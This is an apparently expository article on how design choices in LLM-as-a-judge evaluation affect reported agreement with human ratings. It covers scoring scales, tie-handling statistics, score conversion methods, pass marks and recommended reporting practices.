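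Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They combined each of three prompts with each of four scales and converted every score to the 1–7 scale their human raters used. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average bias by up to 0.93 points. Most effects were far smaller, since the average bias over all designs was 0.11 points. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale.

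### Different human labels and statistics

Published tests also differ in what the human raters did. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories, such as grammatical or ungrammatical, and with Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. Where several people had rated each text, they estimated an upper limit on agreement by comparing one person's answers with the combined answers of all. The table gives some results for GPT-4o.

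| Dataset | Human labels | Statistic | GPT-4o | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Categories | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | Categories | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | Graded | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Plausibility of replies (Switchboard) | 1–5 | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | 0–6 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
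| English–German translation, 2023 | 0–100 slider | Spearman | 0.22 | None |

Each statistic suits its type of label, but GPT-4o's average kappa of 0.28 and average Spearman correlation of 0.50 don't show that it handles graded ratings better than categorical ones, since the two statistics measure different things. The drop from 0.63 to 0.22 on translations isn't evidence against sliders either, because the translations and the raters also changed. Spearman's correlation can't show whether GPT-4o's scores match the human ones, because it compares only their rank order.

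The way a study handles invalid answers also affects the correlation it reports. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced them with random labels, and one model, Starling-7B, gave a valid answer only 70% of the time. Replacing 30% of a judge's scores at random lowers a correlation of 0.60 to roughly 0.42. A study that dropped the invalid answers could report 0.60 for the same judge.

Correlations from different studies may not be comparable even when the texts and human ratings are the same. On the expert-rated news summaries, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation is 0.35 in JUDGE-BENCH, while Liu and colleagues reported 0.50 for the older GPT-4. The two studies used different prompts and computed the score differently, so GPT-4 wasn't necessarily the better judge.

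### How ties change the order of judges

Judges on different scales produce different numbers of ties, and studies differ on whether a tie is a mistake. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied ties in data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. When two systems translated the same English text into German, human experts gave both translations the same score 53% of the time, mostly because neither contained an error. Two automatic metrics trained to predict decimal scores tied on about 1% of pairs. GPT-4, prompted for a quality score, tied on 70%.

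Many of GPT-4's ties were therefore probably right, but the usual versions of Kendall's tau give no credit for a tie that people share. Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler statistic that does. With C for the pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order, B for the pairs that both tie, and P for all pairs,

accuracy = (C + B) / P

Suppose people rate five texts 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1. A coarse judge on a 1–5 scale gives them 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. A fine judge on a 0–100 scale gives them 91, 88, 84, 50 and 40. The coarse judge misses the difference between the last two texts, and the fine judge separates three texts that people rated the same.

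| How ties count | Coarse judge | Fine judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied by humans left out, judge's ties count as errors | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy with credit for shared ties | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The same accuracy after tie calibration | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The coarse judge does better on two rows and worse on three, although the scores are the same in every row. The last row counts two texts as tied if their scores differ by at most a threshold ε. Tie calibration tries every score difference in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. Here that is ε = 7, which ties the first three texts but not the last two. Calibration doesn't help the coarse judge, because a threshold can only add ties, not break existing ones.

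The choice of statistic had a similar effect in the real data. Among 18 entries, GPT-4 came first by tau-b, 15th by a version of tau that counts the judge's ties as errors, and sixth by tie-calibrated accuracy.

One of the 18 was a baseline that ties every pair. Its accuracy was 0.534, and the best metric reached only 0.605. The WMT contests of 2024 and 2025 both used tie-calibrated accuracy for single translations, but the baseline was much lower in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 0.193 for a metric that uses only the source text and so can't distinguish between translations of the same text. An accuracy of 0.55, barely above the baseline in 2024, was among the best results in 2025.

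When a judge gives two answers the same score, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts the tie as lost resolution if people agree on which answer is better and as correct if they don't. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 and still tied on 67% of pairs. For 3,662 of the tied pairs, the reference scores favoured one answer. When asked to compare the two answers in these pairs directly, GPT-5 chose one in 97.9% of them and was right in 78.5%. So in most of these ties, the model could detect a difference that its scores didn't show.

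Using a judge's scores to pick one text requires a rule for breaking ties. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a judge to pick the best of eight attempts at each of 40 tables. The judge's picks recovered 14.2% of the possible improvement when the earliest tied attempt won, 6.1% when the latest won, and 19.1% when ties were broken at random. None of these results was distinguishable from picking one of the eight attempts at random.

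### Limits of tie calibration

Tie calibration picks each judge's threshold on the same data used to compare the judges. Deutsch and colleagues consider this fair because every metric gets its best threshold. But a judge with finer scores has more thresholds to choose from, which may give it an advantage on a small sample. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) found that WMT's evaluation methods at the time favoured continuous metrics.

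Choosing the threshold on other data avoids this problem, but the threshold may not fit the new data. For Chinese–English translations, a threshold chosen on one year's data worked poorly on the next year's, probably because the share of pairs that people tied had risen from 23% to 41%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead picks the threshold that makes the judge tie as often as people do. This uses less information from the human ratings, since it ignores which pairs people tied, but it assumes that a good judge should tie exactly as often as people do.

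Accuracy also treats a small difference in quality like a large one. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) treated two further rounds of human ratings as metrics, and tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them only fifth and eighth for English–German. Their alternative takes the score differences between translations of the same text, pools them over all texts and computes Pearson's correlation. It ranked the two human rounds first and second, but a single extreme score can distort it.

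Correlations computed separately for each source text can also mislead because researchers usually leave out texts where the metric gives every translation the same score, which makes the correlation undefined. MaTESe, a metric with many ties, had a tau-b of 0.281 on the 773 texts that remained, compared with 0.270 for Metric-X on 1,133 texts. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, at 0.296.

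### Three ways to convert scores

Absolute agreement requires scores on the same range. Linear rescaling, the formula for normalised scores, needs only the ends of the two scales. Percentile matching gives a score the value that holds the same position in another set of scores, so the median of one set becomes the median of the other. A monotone map uses human ratings of some of the texts to estimate what each of the judge's scores is worth. Isotonic regression, the standard method, finds the function f that never decreases and minimises

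Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the judge's score for a text and yᵢ the human rating. In practice, it starts with the average human rating for each of the judge's scores. Wherever a higher score has a lower average, it merges the two and gives both their combined average.

The example below converts scores from the earlier 0–100 judge, which used only 80, 85, 90 and 95, to a 1–5 scale. The percentile column matches these scores by percentile to those of the 1–5 judge, which gave 5% of the texts a 1, 15% a 2, 30% a 3, 35% a 4 and 15% a 5. The human averages are invented.

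| Score | Share of texts | Linear | Percentile | Average human rating | Monotone map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 4.2 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 85 | 40% | 4.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 30% | 4.6 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 95 | 10% | 4.8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Linear rescaling puts all the texts between 4.2 and 4.8, while percentile matching spreads them from 2 to 5. The monotone map gives scores of 85 and 90 the same value because people didn't rate the texts scored 90 higher than those scored 85.

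| Method | What it assumes | Statistics it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal steps, and the same use of the range by both raters | ICC, weighted kappa, error |
| Percentile | Both sets of scores cover equally good texts | The same and Pearson, and also Spearman and tau if scores merge |
| Monotone map | A higher score never means a worse text, and new texts resemble the rated ones | The same as for percentile matching |

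The assumption behind linear rescaling can fail even for judges with identical prompts. Lavie and colleagues used isotonic regression to estimate how large a gap between two translation systems' average judge scores gives an 80% chance that their human ratings differ significantly. The gap was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1, 3.7 for Claude 4, 1.9 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.37 for Llama 4 Maverick. A two-point lead is therefore large enough to meet the 80% threshold when DeepSeek V3 is the judge, but not when GPT-4.1 is.

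Percentile matching removes any difference in severity between two judges, including a real one. It works for comparing their rankings but can't show which one is too generous. A monotone map can correct a generous judge, but it returns averages, so its scores vary less than individual human ratings. It must also be fitted on texts outside the final test, or the test will favor the judges with the most distinct scores to adjust. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) sets aside a fixed test set and divides the remaining human labels between choosing judges, fitting the conversion and validating it.

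### A pass mark of 4 out of 5

If a team accepts texts that score at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and then switches to a 0–100 judge, the linear equivalent of its pass mark is 75, not 80, because 4 normalises to (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

Rounding further lowers the 0–100 equivalent of a 4 out of 5. A perfectly consistent judge that answers in whole numbers gives at least a 4 whenever its underlying score is 3.5 or higher, which is 62.5 or higher on the 0–100 scale. If underlying scores are spread evenly, 37.5% of texts pass a threshold of 4 out of 5, but only 20% pass a threshold of 80 out of 100.

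Crowding can have the opposite effect. The 0–100 judge in the example never gives less than 80, so every text passes, while 50% pass with the 1–5 judge. No pass mark on the 0–100 scale would pass exactly 50%, because 80% of texts score at least 85 and 40% score at least 90. Under the monotone map, only a score of 95 corresponds to an average human rating of 4 or more.

The pass mark should be based on human decisions about a sample of texts. For each candidate mark, the team can count the bad texts that pass and the good texts that fail, then choose the mark with the most acceptable mix of errors. The team has to repeat this for each judge and each scale.

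### Single texts and whole systems

A judge can rate single texts or, by averaging its scores over many texts, rank the systems that wrote them, and it can do well at one task and badly at the other. In the 2025 WMT contest, GPT-4.1 shared first place for ranking translation systems, with an agreement of 0.849, but was in the 18th group for rating single translations, with 0.489. The old metric chrF, which only counts the character strings a translation shares with a human one, was in the fourth group for systems (0.789) and the second for single translations (0.554).

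Lavie and colleagues say that language models' weak results in scoring single translations need further analysis. Coarse scores may be part of the explanation. Human raters seldom gave tied scores in the 2025 data, so a judge that gives many ties loses accuracy that calibration can't restore. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) notes that averages over hundreds of texts almost never tie.

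That paper introduced the statistic that WMT now uses for systems, soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives the p-value for one being better than the other, once from human ratings (pₕ) and once from the judge's scores (pⱼ). The statistic is the average over all pairs of

1 − |pₕ − pⱼ|

If people clearly prefer one system (pₕ = 0.01) and the judge's scores favor it only weakly (pⱼ = 0.40), soft accuracy gives the pair 0.61, while plain accuracy gives it full credit. In 2025, soft accuracy separated the metrics into 20 groups, compared with 10 for plain accuracy.

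Averaging over texts removes most rounding error but not a bias towards one system. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.1 points on a 1–5 scale, and each of the judge's scores has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 texts from each system, an unbiased judge ranks them correctly about 76% of the time, and with 1,000 texts about 99%. If the judge scores each of B's texts 0.2 points too high because of their style, it ranks the systems wrongly about 76% of the time with 100 texts and about 99% with 1,000.

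Averaging also works only if the texts vary enough to get different scores. If every text from both systems deserves a score between 3.6 and 4.4, a judge that rounds consistently gives them all a 4, and adding more texts like these won't separate the systems.

Some developers train translation systems to score well on an automatic metric, which biases the metric towards those systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have had such training, agreement for the metric COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. A language model may also overrate its own answers when it judges them alongside others. Dilanni and Deutsch's correlation is fairly insensitive to a bias towards one system, so a good result on single texts doesn't rule out such a bias.

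The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that outliers often lead to false confidence in a metric. For example, if people give four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73 and the judge gives them 72, 70, 73 and 71, Pearson's correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system that both rate 20 raises it to 0.998.

A similar effect can inflate agreement on single texts. Dilanni and Deutsch report that a metric using only the source text reached a correlation of 0.262 because some texts are harder to translate than others. When they compared only translations of the same text, the correlation was zero.

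### A procedure for comparing judges

The order of these steps matters, because the early ones decide what the later ones can show.

1. Give all the judges the same texts, and compare them with the same human ratings. If the judges will rank systems, include several systems of similar quality.
2. Run each judge on at least two scales, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 100, with the same criteria. Rerun one scale to measure random variation.
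3. Convert the finer scores to the coarser scale and round them. A score of 85 out of 100 becomes 4.4 on a 1–5 scale and then 4. Keep both versions.
4. Set aside some of the texts for choosing tie thresholds and fitting any monotone map.
5. On the remaining texts, compute accuracy with credit for shared ties, next to the accuracy of tying every pair, and an absolute statistic such as the ICC. For systems, add soft pairwise accuracy and each judge's average error for each system.
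6. Compute a paired interval for the difference between two judges on each scale, using the bootstrap described for the pilot with judges in place of scales. To test whether the scale changes the judges' order, subtract one scale's difference from the other's within each draw.

Rounding the finer scores to the coarser scale shows how much of a judge's lower error on finer scales comes from granularity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an average error of 0.44 points on their two finer scales and 0.55 on the two scales with seven whole numbers. If errors follow a bell curve, rounding to seven points alone would raise the error from 0.44 to about 0.50, roughly half the gap. The rest may come from how the judges behave on coarse scales, including their tendency to overrate toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3.

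If one judge leads on both scales and the interval for its lead excludes zero on both, it is the better choice. If its lead disappears after rounding, it is better only for someone who will use the finer scores. If the order of the judges changes between scales, the comparison should use the scale on which the judge will work, and the other result is a reason not to quote a single figure.

Confidence intervals computed by resampling texts don't account for uncertainty from the choice of systems. With six systems there are 15 pairs, so reversing one pair changes plain accuracy by about 0.07.

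### What to report

A reader can compare a new result with others only if the report states:

- the exact model, the full prompt, the range, whether the judge could use decimals, and which points had labels
- how the final score came out of the model, including the temperature and the number of answers averaged
- how many different scores each judge used, how often it tied, and how often people tied
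- who the human raters were, what scale they used, how many rated each text and how well they agreed
- any conversion or tie threshold, and which texts the researchers used to fit it
- the statistic, its treatment of ties, and its value for a judge that ties every pair
- whether the figure describes single texts or systems, and whether it compares texts across different sources
- the number of texts and systems, what happened to invalid answers, and paired intervals for the differences between judges
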